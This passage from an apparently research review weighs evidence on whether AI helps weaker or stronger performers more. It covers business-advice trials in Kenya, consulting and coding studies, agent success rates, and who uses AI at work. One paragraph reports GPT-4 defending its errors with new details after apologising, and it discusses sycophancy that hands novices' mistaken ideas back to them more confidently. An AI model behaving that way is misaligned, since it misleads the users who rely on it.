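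Unlike most of these participants, the support agents had months of practice and saw how customers reacted to each suggestion, which could explain why they learned while others did not. These averages don't show whether weak or strong users lose more skill. But the worst-rated agents at Alibaba used the assistant about twice as often as the best-rated ones, and less educated people in Argentina copied more. If heavy use leads people to practise less, AI could narrow the gap between weak and strong users while they have it but widen the gap in what they can do alone.

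### What the experiments leave out

The test's maximum score probably explains little of the result in Argentina. With AI, about 21% of the more educated group and 13% of the less educated group scored at or very near full marks, so the test may have hidden some of the more educated group's gain and exaggerated the difference between the groups. To account for the whole difference, the more educated people with these scores would each have had to be about 2 standard deviations better than the test could record, even if nobody in the less educated group had any hidden gain.

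A more serious problem is that most of these experiments measure the quality of a text rather than what it achieves. Participants in Argentina got all the information they needed in one short report and finished the whole experiment in about 21 minutes. A real manager would have to find the information, persuade the staff to accept the plan and deal with the consequences if it failed.

In the Alibaba trial, customers gave higher ratings on average when agents used the assistant, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant helped agents communicate, but it could not authorise a refund that company rules did not allow. In the Kenyan trial of business advice, which measured revenue and profit, the weaker businesses did worse with the advice (see *Where AI helps stronger performers most*).

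The experiments also provide little evidence about people who cannot do a task at all. Half of the less educated group in Argentina found the cause of the problem without AI, because the researchers had made sure the task was possible for them. The support agents had all been trained and were already doing the job. The results therefore count against the claim that people who do better without a technology gain more from it, at least for tasks like these. The experiments do not test the amplification thesis's other claim, that people who can do almost nothing without a technology gain almost nothing from it.

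Even a large gain on a task may not help a weaker worker keep a job. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger describes a separate study with Seyed Hosseini in which the number of junior employees fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while the number of senior employees hardly changed. These firms may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. If AI lets a beginner do nearly as well as an expert, an employer might hire more beginners or decide that the expert and the AI can do the work without them.

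## Where AI helps stronger performers most

A shopkeeper who asks an AI model how to raise profits needs more judgement than a customer support agent who is given a suggested reply. The model may offer five ideas, and the shopkeeper has to work out which one suits the shop, find the money to try it and notice in time if it isn't working. Two shopkeepers could therefore get the same advice and end up with very different profits.

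In *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, An (2025) divides the user's share of such work into defining the problem, judging the model's answers and refining them. An predicts that AI will narrow gaps between users on routine tasks with well-known answers, and widen them on tasks where all three require judgement. The prediction is plausible, but An's own evidence comes from informally observing 10 to 20 colleagues at one company, who were doing different tasks.

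### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice with 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés. They randomly assigned 322 owners to get a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. People rarely read such guides, but offering them meant both groups had a similar reason to tell the researchers that business was going well.

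The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a number to read more about one. The researchers warned owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. They surveyed everyone three times beforehand and four times afterwards, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single index. As planned, they split the owners into a weaker and a stronger half by how their businesses had performed before the trial. Each half had its own comparison group, so regression to the mean can't explain the results.

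The final version appeared in the journal *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The table gives its results, with p-values from the appendix. A p-value is the chance that luck alone would produce an effect at least that large.

| Owners | Effect of the AI assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | No detectable effect | 0.32 |
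| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 |
| Stronger half | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.07 |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 SD | 0.01 |

The evidence that the assistant hurt weaker businesses is better than the evidence that it helped stronger ones, even though the estimated gain is larger than the loss. Revenue and profit probably vary more among stronger businesses, which makes any effect on them harder to estimate precisely. A February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues had the same imbalance, with a p-value of 0.007 for the loss and 0.07 for the gain. The difference in effect between the weaker and stronger halves is statistically significant in both versions, and this result matters most for judging who gains more.

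The trial supports part of Toyama's thesis, that people who do better without a technology gain more from it. But if the AI were a multiplier, the weaker owners should have gained a little or nothing, and they instead did worse than similar owners who had only the guides. Their result looks more like the earlier hypothetical case of the user who accepts all ten of an AI's suggestions.

Owners reported their own revenue and profit, and such reports are less reliable than audited accounts. But if owners had wanted to please the researchers, the weaker ones with the assistant would have reported gains rather than losses. The assistant sometimes recommended keeping records, so some owners may have reported lower profits because they discovered they had been overestimating them. Few owners dropped out, with 97% completing every survey.

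The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements and kept only those who completed all three early surveys. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for about a year. More than half had finished college, and only a tenth had never attended. So the "weaker" owners were mostly young, educated people with new businesses, and the trial can't show how AI advice would affect people with little schooling, such as a market trader who left school at twelve.

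### Why the weaker businesses did worse

Otis and colleagues have given two different explanations. In the 2024 draft, they thought that weaker owners asked about harder problems. One wrote that a shop was going bankrupt because nobody was buying, while an owner in an easier position asked how best to spend 20,000 shillings on expanding. A chatbot can't end a drought or bring back lost customers, and trying its suggestions costs money.

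To measure how hard the questions were, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They compared each question with two example questions, one from a business in deep trouble and one from a business with few problems. Weaker owners' questions were closer to the troubled business's example by 0.22 standard deviations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10).

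The journal version drops this explanation. According to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the two halves differed in which advice they chose to follow, not in what they asked or what the assistant told them. The appendix by Otis and colleagues shows that both halves used the assistant similarly, with a median of 15 pieces of advice in each half among owners who asked it anything.

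David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners picked advice that fitted their business. In the clearest examples from the stronger half, a poultry farmer bought chicks the assistant had recommended and sold them for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150, and an internet café owner added a small salon and found backup power for blackouts. A typical example from the weaker half lists only discounts and advertisements. The researchers picked these cases to show the contrast, so most owners' choices were presumably less distinct.

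A result in the appendix makes this explanation less convincing. Without the assistant, 41% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business. The assistant raised this share to roughly 53%, close to the 55% of stronger owners who mentioned them without any AI. In this respect, the assistant made weaker owners behave more like stronger ones.

Discounts and advertisements therefore can't be bad for every business. Stronger owners may use them more skilfully, or may simply be able to afford them. A shop that makes 30 shillings on every 100 of sales can cut its prices by 10% and still make a profit, while a shop that makes 5 can't. If affordability explains the difference, the weaker owners lacked money as much as judgement. Both are part of capacity, but they need different remedies. The trial can't separate them, because an owner's earlier profits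 reflect skill, savings, location and luck.

The change of explanation doesn't undermine the main result, because the researchers had planned the comparison between weaker and stronger owners in advance, but the reason for the result is still uncertain. Researchers could learn more from a new trial that gives some weaker owners a human coach to help them choose among the suggestions, and others a small grant. Holtz mentions some evidence that adding human coaches helps, and thinks a slightly different version of the assistant could benefit the great majority of owners. At a few dollars per person, it would also be much cheaper than ordinary business training.

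### Tasks the model gets wrong

AI advice is most dangerous when it is wrong but looks right. An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first published in 2023, tested GPT-4 both on tasks it could do well and on tasks where its advice could be wrong but convincing. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI and expertise, reports that on the tasks GPT-4 could do well, consultants who had been below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. The two gains would be equal in points only if the stronger consultants' starting scores were about 2.5 times those of the weaker ones, so AI probably narrowed the absolute gap as well as the relative one.

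The researchers also set a task that looked similar but was just beyond what GPT-4 could do. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The lead researcher said this happened because people "switch off their brains" and follow the model.

The 19 points in this second result are an average for everyone, so they don't show that bad advice does most harm to weaker users, though people often read them that way. An writes that less skilled consultants were more likely to be misled, but also that all consultants benefited roughly equally on the suitable tasks, which does not match the figures of 43% and 17%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can do worse by relying on AI, but poor evidence about which people are most at risk.

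Skilled users can also struggle to check a model's work. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes a study in which more than 70 Boston Consulting Group consultants checked GPT-4's work on a business problem. When they pointed out errors, the model often apologised and then defended the same answer with new details. The opposite fault is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever the user believes. An expert can use that to steer the model towards a better answer, but a novice with a mistaken idea gets it back in more confident language, so sycophancy would widen the gap between them. A model that defends its errors might trouble the expert too, and both would do better to check its answer against something else, such as a calculation or a colleague.

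In 2025, MIT disowned a widely cited 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students because it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper claimed that an AI tool for discovering new materials had helped the best scientists in a large laboratory most, which seemed to be strong evidence that people with good judgement benefit more from AI. The paper is not evidence for either side, and reviews that still include it overstate the case that AI helps stronger performers most.

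### Doing somebody else's job

A person can be a strong performer at one task and a novice at another. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment at IG Group, a trading company, in which 78 employees used AI to plan and write investment articles for its website. Twelve were web analysts, whose job this already was, 26 worked in marketing, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. The table gives their average marks out of 5.

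| Group | Planning the article | Writing the article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, everyone planned about equally well. In writing, the marketing specialists nearly matched the web analysts, while the technology specialists were about 13% behind. The researchers think AI can help people do a job close to their own, but that people from more distant jobs lack the knowledge to use its output. They think planning was easier to transfer because it follows a template, whereas good writing depends on experience that is hard to put into rules.

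These marks all come from people who had AI, so they show how well each group did with it, not how much each group gained from it. If the technology specialists would have scored 2 without AI and the web analysts 3.8, the specialists would have gained 1.42 points and the analysts only 0.16, and AI would have closed most of the gap between them. The web analysts' average comes from only twelve people, so one or two unusually good or bad articles could have moved it noticeably.

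AI also cut the average planning time from 63 minutes to 23, and the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. An employer may find that saving this much time is well worth a 13% drop in article quality, but not if a single error in an investment article could cost readers their savings.

AI can also sometimes contribute what a colleague would. *Who the Agent Rewards* also describes an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it. People with few knowledgeable colleagues to ask might gain more from this than people with many.

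### Skill at using AI

If users have to judge and refine a model's output, skill at judging and refining may matter more than knowing the subject. Anand and Idan tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use textbooks, videos, one another and anything else except a language model.

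On the final exam, the ChatGPT group scored 56% and the others 48%. Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, and knowing more about the subject beforehand made no significant difference either. But students who were better at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained significantly more. Beginners with this skill gained the most, and those without it gained much less.

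Anand and Idan conclude that AI reduces the old inequality in knowledge and creates a new one in skill at using AI. Their evidence is too weak to show that the old inequality shrinks, because a trial with only 179 students could easily have missed an advantage for those with better grades. Significant results from such small trials also tend to exaggerate the true effect, so skill at using AI may matter less than they found.

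Anand and Idan also give conflicting accounts of how they measured skill at using AI. They list it among the things students rated in a questionnaire, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour and did not ask for a rating. If students rated themselves, their ratings may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups that took the exam may not have been comparable.

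Skill at using AI may be linked to older kinds of advantage. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, more educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions. If schools and good jobs teach people to ask clear questions and doubt the answers, inequality in AI skill will largely follow existing inequality in education and employment.

Practice may help as well. In Anthropic's usage data, as summarised by NeuronFeed, people who had used its model Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate than newer users. But people who get little out of a model tend to stop using it, so those who remain after six months would look more skilled even if nobody had learned anything.

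Anand and Idan found a simple way to make skill at using AI matter less. They gave some of the beginners with ChatGPT a list of the important topics in a sensible order. These students scored 45%, against 38% for beginners without the list, and their scores were less spread out. The list seemed to help most where students were worst at using AI. Both results were significant only at the looser 10% level. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. Like the software that chose exercises for pupils in Delhi, the list spared students from having to decide what to study next, which weaker students find hard.

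*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school pupils practised English for six weeks with an assistant based on GPT-4. The programme raised English scores by 0.23 SD. Pupils at every level benefited, but girls and pupils who had started with better results gained most. In the Delhi trial, by contrast, weak and strong pupils gained about the same. The Nigerian pupils with the chatbot also had extra sessions after school, so some of the benefit may have come from more practice.

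### Experienced programmers

Programming should be a good test of whether AI rewards judgement, because a program can look correct and still fail. In an early study, run in the first half of 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. METR's update on this research (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, the 16 developers nevertheless believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

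Expertise did not guarantee a benefit from the AI tools of the time. But the trial included no experienced-versus-novice comparison, so we can't tell whether novices would have gained more or less. These developers also knew their projects extremely well, so an AI had less to add.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Among the participants, 30% to 50% didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks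 randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The people who would gain most from AI are the least willing to join the comparison group, which is a serious problem for any study of who gains most. Asking people how much they gain is not a good substitute. In a later survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in 2025.

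Records of finished work avoid both problems. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise AI-written code and applied it to over 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' new Python functions (small, self-contained blocks of code). Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%.

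Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American developer's output at different times. Moving from no AI to the average level of use was associated with 3.6% more contributions a quarter. The increase came entirely from senior developers, whose contributions rose by 6.2%. There was no significant change among early-career developers. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. Senior developers who used AI also experimented more with unfamiliar software libraries, so AI may have helped them move into new kinds of work.

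The study has some weaknesses. Developers chose when to use AI, and they may have used it more in quarters when they were busy anyway. A significant result for seniors and an insignificant one for juniors would not by itself show that AI's effect differs between the two groups. The number of contributions is a crude measure of output, because one developer may submit a day's work in a single piece and another in ten.

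*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found the opposite in its company trials, with larger gains for less experienced developers. MIT Sloan reports that more senior developers in those trials gained 8% to 13%. The difference may come partly from what the studies counted. A junior developer at a company gets tasks that someone else has defined, while a volunteer on an open-source project has to decide what is worth doing and persuade others to accept it.

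Reviews of the wider research have not settled who benefits most. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that five studies report larger benefits for junior developers. Results for senior developers include smaller gains, no gains, losses, and benefits that only they receive. AI also tends to help less as tasks become more complex. *Vibe Coding* (2026) likewise finds gains concentrated among inexperienced developers and on new projects, but notes that no study has varied only the model generation while holding experience and task complexity constant. An apparent change over time in who benefits could therefore reflect better models, different tasks or different developers.

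### Coding agents

Most of these studies are about tools that suggest code or answer questions. With an agent, the user writes less code and makes more decisions about what the code should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

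An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must follow and noticed when it broke one. A senior engineer trying a new programming language could count as a beginner. Anthropic counted a success as verified only when there was hard evidence, such as passed tests. It compared sessions that matched on kind of task, value, month and subject.

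| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference was between novices and people with intermediate knowledge, so a working grasp of the problem was nearly as useful as mastery. A typical instruction from an expert also led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for one from a novice.

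These success rates don't show whether agents help experts more, because they were measured with AI and nobody knows how the same people would have done without it. Suppose experts would have completed 20% of their tasks without the agent and novices none. The agent would then have raised the experts' rate by 13 percentage points, to 33%, and the novices' rate by 15 points. The Jester's comparison of two baseball players had the same weakness.

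The ratings are also partly circular, because the model judged both expertise and success from the same conversation, and a user whose project is going well will probably sound more competent. Experts may also be more likely to ask for tests, which would give them more verified successes even if their programs were no better. The narrower gap in partial success suggests that requests for tests could explain some of the gap in verified success.

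In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Coding skill seems to have mattered much less than knowledge of the problem. The agent could write the code that the accountant couldn't, but it couldn't supply the rules the code had to follow. So the same agent can substitute for one skill and complement another, much as AI did for the chemist in the earlier example who couldn't code.

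Experience still affects how programmers use agents. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises Suproteem Sarkar's study of the coding tool Cursor, which found that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With older tools that only completed a line or two of code, less experienced developers accepted more. LeadDev reports that experienced developers also more often asked the agent to explain code or draw up a plan. They may get better code because they prepare more carefully, but acceptance rates don't measure how much developers gain from the code.

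Junior engineers may be gaining as much from AI as senior ones. In the *AI Impact Report* (2026) from the company DX, juniors who used AI every day saved 4.9 hours a week, and the most senior engineers who did so saved 4.8. Senior engineers spend more of their week reviewing code and mentoring, so their 4.8 hours may be a larger share of their coding time.

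## Unequal access, and AI that does the whole task

In most of the trials so far, researchers supplied the AI and gave people a reason to use it. Outside trials, people have to get access to AI, pay for it and decide it is worth their time. Toyama listed unequal access and unequal motivation as two other reasons the better-off gain more from technology, and these trials can't test either. If mostly well-paid people use AI, it could widen the gap between rich and poor even if it helps weaker users more in every experiment.

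### Who uses AI at work

In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. In late 2025, Gallup found that 66% of employees who could work from home used AI, compared with 32% of those who couldn't. Leaders used it more than managers, and managers more than the people they managed. In early 2026, Gallup reported that 21% of leaders who used AI said it had been extremely good for their productivity, compared with 13% of users who managed nobody.

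Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked 20,275 American workers how much time AI saved them. A third used it at least once a month and said it saved them an hour a week or more.

| Workers | Share who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| With a graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
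| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| In information and technology | 74% |
| In hospitality or service | 20% |

Just 8% of workers received half of all the hours saved. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by the worker's household income, the top 10% received 68% of the benefit. That figure partly reflects existing inequality, because the same saved hour counts for more in a richer household.

Most of the education gap in who saves time with AI comes from whether people use it at all. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. About 80% of the users with graduate degrees and 67% of the users with high school diplomas saved at least an hour a week. If 74% of high school graduates had used AI and the same 67% of users had saved that much time, 49% of all high school graduates would have done so, and the gap would have been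 10 points instead of 39. This estimate probably exaggerates the effect of wider use, because many people who don't use AI have jobs in which it would help less.

Lazer and colleagues recruited people online, but they found about as many AI users as Gallup, which samples at random. The time savings are less reliable because they are workers' own estimates, and the developers METR studied thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Workers also may not keep the time they save. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said their employer now expected more work, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

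These surveys can't show that AI is widening the gaps. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already, so they would be ahead even without it.

Differences between countries are harder to judge. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) reports that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far more than earlier AI tools that required technical knowledge, and attributes this partly to people being able to use it in ordinary language. But fast growth from a low start can leave a country further behind. If use rises from 2% to 8% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 45% in a rich one, the gap grows from 28 percentage points to 37, even though use in the poor country has quadrupled.

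### Access without use

Many people could use AI but don't. Gallup found that 49% of employees worked for an organisation that had introduced AI, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week. Similarly, pupils in Uttar Pradesh hardly used Khan Academy, a free website, until somebody organised sessions.

Organisation seems to matter in offices too. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported the use of AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of users without it. Both results are correlations, and may arise because managers encourage AI, and employers pay for training, mainly where AI is useful anyway.

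Toyama's idea of motivation covers two different reasons for not using a technology. A person may not want what it offers, or it may offer them little. A hotel cleaner who doesn't use a chatbot at work may be as ambitious as the hotel's accountant but have less use for one, because it can't change sheets. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup AI had reduced the time they spent searching and writing. People whose jobs involve little searching or writing have less to gain, however motivated they are.

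Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report based on conversations with Claude, shows what people do with AI when they are free to choose. The June 2026 edition found that personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026). Weekend users asked more about their feelings, health and investments, and conversations about starting a business also peaked then. So people use AI in their free time for more than entertainment, which is what Toyama mostly saw young men use village PCs for.

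In the evenings and at weekends, the work that people still did with Claude shifted towards well-paid jobs such as marketing manager and programmer, and away from secretarial work and telephone sales. These are shares of conversations, so the managers' share would rise if secretaries stopped work at the end of the day, even if managers did no extra work. The shift therefore doesn't show that well-paid people are more motivated.

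### Falling prices and rising bills

Cost is becoming a smaller obstacle to any given use of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of maths, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

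How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies are losing money, so investors are paying part of users' bills. Some of the fall could reverse if the companies had to make a profit.

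If prices fell 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. People with little money would then get the same help as everyone else, but later. The delay may be short for ordinary tasks. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less on several measures.

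Bills can still rise, because people give AI more to do as it improves. Companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text the model reads or writes. Sharp and colleagues note that complex tasks need more tokens and that stronger models tend to cost more per token. If the price falls 13-fold but a user starts giving agents jobs that take 40 times as much computing, the bill roughly triples. AI companies' own spending is rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that pays for training new models, so it doesn't measure what users pay.

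### When an agent does every step

With a chatbot, the beginner who wanted to build a hotel's booking website would have to ask for code, run it and report what went wrong. An agent writes, runs and fixes the code itself after the beginner describes what the hotel needs. The beginner still has to choose the goal, check the result and pay for it, but no longer needs to know how to program.

METR measures how much work an agent can take over by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

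ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a length given as 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

METR found this progress mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked, and agents are less reliable on other tasks. For example, Newsroom America reported that METR's models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest, some of its staff's work, and none met the standard it expected of an employee.

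An agent that succeeds half the time is also much more useful to someone who can recognise its failures. The beginner can check whether the website allows the same room to be booked twice, but probably wouldn't notice that it stores guests' card details where a thief could read them. A programmer would know to check how those details are stored. On this job, an agent removes the programmer's advantage in writing code but not in checking it.

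### Whether users hold better models back

People sometimes get worse results by editing an AI's work than by leaving it unchanged. On the analysis and writing tasks in Merali's trial, professionals without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7, and those with AI averaged 4.3. The strongest models scored over 6 on the same tasks alone. People raised the work of weaker models from about 3.5 to 4.3, but lowered the work of the strongest ones to the same level. A beginner who handed in a strong model's answer unchanged would therefore have outscored the typical professional who edited it. In some biology trials, models also outscored the novices they were helping (see *Biological misuse: novices and experts*).

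Merali's explanation, that people stopped once their work seemed good enough, doesn't quite fit the incentives. Anyone who scored 5 or more earned a bonus that raised their pay from $15 to $30, and a strong model's answer would usually have earned it. So participants may not have realised that the model's answer was better than their own, or they may never have seen an answer that good, perhaps because they asked the model about only part of the task. Both explanations involve a lack of skill at using AI, which Anand and Idan also found to matter.

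The trial averaged only around 40 people per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement with better models. Its tasks also took only about 26 minutes. On tasks that required other software, such as spreadsheets or email, AI raised earnings by only $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on the others. But Merali's participants had to operate that software themselves, whereas an agent could do it for them.

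A user who delegates everything to a strong model benefits from its full ability but also accepts all its mistakes. Consultants who relied on GPT-4 for a task just beyond its ability did worse than those who worked without it. Deciding when to accept an answer unchanged takes judgement, at least until models are reliable enough that accepting it is nearly always right.

### Whether money replaces skill

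Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a job and each attempt costs $50. A user with $50 gets one attempt. A user with $200 gets four, and if failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. The extra $150 helps only if someone or something can identify the successful attempt.

| User | Chance of ending up with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Anyone, one attempt | 50% |
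| Novice, four attempts, with a reliable automatic test | 94% |
| Novice, four attempts, no test, choosing at random | 50% |
| Expert, four attempts, no test, always recognising success | 94% |

Money can replace a user's skill when software can check the result. Otherwise it complements skill, because it helps an expert but is wasted on a novice. The novice could still make up for the missing skill by paying an expert to do the checking. However, real failures are not independent, and four copies of one model will often make the same mistake, which may even make the wrong answer look more convincing.

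*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at an organisation with plenty of AI agents. By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, and human attention became the bottleneck. Hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. Junior technical jobs also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

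If this is typical, agents change which skills are scarce, but skill still matters. Anthropic is not a typical employer, though, because it makes the agents and its staff know them unusually well. A small business might be limited much more by how much it can spend on agents than by how much time it has to read their work.

Surveys can't separate the two either, because people with higher incomes tend to have more education. Researchers could test whether money replaces skill by giving novices and experts the same agent and randomly assigning each person a small or large budget. The larger budget should narrow the gap between the two groups if money replaces skill, and widen it if money complements skill.

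The amplification thesis could hold whether or not money replaces skill, because capacity includes both. But if money does replace skill, an unskilled person with a large budget would gain a lot from AI, while a skilled person without one could fall behind. The same question arises about attackers who pay for automated break-ins (see *Cybercrime and fraud: unskilled attackers, skilled attackers and defenders*).

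### Agentic inequality

Sharp and colleagues argue that inequality in AI agents has three dimensions: whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. They think this inequality differs from earlier technological divides because someone with many agents is more like the manager of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Agents may also compete directly, as when a buyer's agent negotiates a price with a seller's agent. They think agents could also reduce inequality, since cheap ones could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out, or let a new company do work that once required a large staff.

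The evidence is strongest for unequal availability, since AI use clearly rises with income and education. But the surveys count chatbots as well as agents, and some people who don't use AI have chosen not to.

There is less evidence that a better agent leaves its user better off. Companies charge more for stronger models, but people in Merali's trial got equally good results with strong and weak ones. An agent's quality depends on what it has access to as well as on its model. Two agents could reason equally well, but only one might be able to use a company's database or a bank's payment system. Whoever controls that access can decide who benefits, however cheap the models become.

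Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups of agents did better, particularly on hard tasks. The benefit is much smaller when the agents are all alike. These experiments measured how well the agents performed, not whether people who could afford more agents got ahead of people who couldn't.

Most of the social consequences in the paper are forecasts, such as dominant firms increasing their lead, sellers' agents manipulating shoppers, and swarms of agents overwhelming public consultations. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are "novel and largely unmeasured". They also doubt that weaker workers will keep the gains seen in earlier experiments once agents run whole processes. Their doubt is reasonable, but there is as little evidence that those gains will disappear as there is that they will continue.

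Their point about competition could matter most, because falling prices wouldn't solve the problem. A tenant claiming a housing benefit needs an agent that can complete the form, and it makes no difference if the landlord has a better one. If the two agents haggle over the rent, though, the landlord's better agent could cost the tenant money. An agent that is a year behind may be adequate for the form. But if the length of tasks that the best agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. Cheap models would keep improving, but the tenant's agent could still be a year behind the landlord's in every negotiation.

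## Whether technology strengthens existing intentions or changes them

A tenant and a landlord haggling over rent want opposite things, and so do a burglar and a hotel owner. If AI helps both sides, it isn't obvious whether the result is more harm or less. Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

1. Technology serves good and bad aims alike.
2. Technology serves bad aims more than good ones.
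3. Technology changes what people want.

The amplification thesis implies only that technology serves good and bad aims alike. Technology would favour bad aims only if something else were also true, such as attackers adopting new tools faster than the people they attack. If technology changes what people want, the thesis is incomplete, because Toyama treats intent as something people bring to the technology.

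Even a technology that helps both sides equally can change the amount of harm. Suppose rebels attempt 100 attacks a month and the government stops some of them. Phones let the rebels attempt 20% more attacks, but they also let the government stop a 20% larger share, because witnesses can call in warnings.

| | Share stopped without phones | Successful attacks | Share stopped with phones | Successful attacks |
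|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak government | 10% | 90 | 12% | 106 |
| Strong government | 70% | 30 | 84% | 19 |

Violence rises under the weak government and falls under the strong one, even though phones help every party by the same 20%. A change in violence therefore doesn't prove whether a technology favours good or bad aims.

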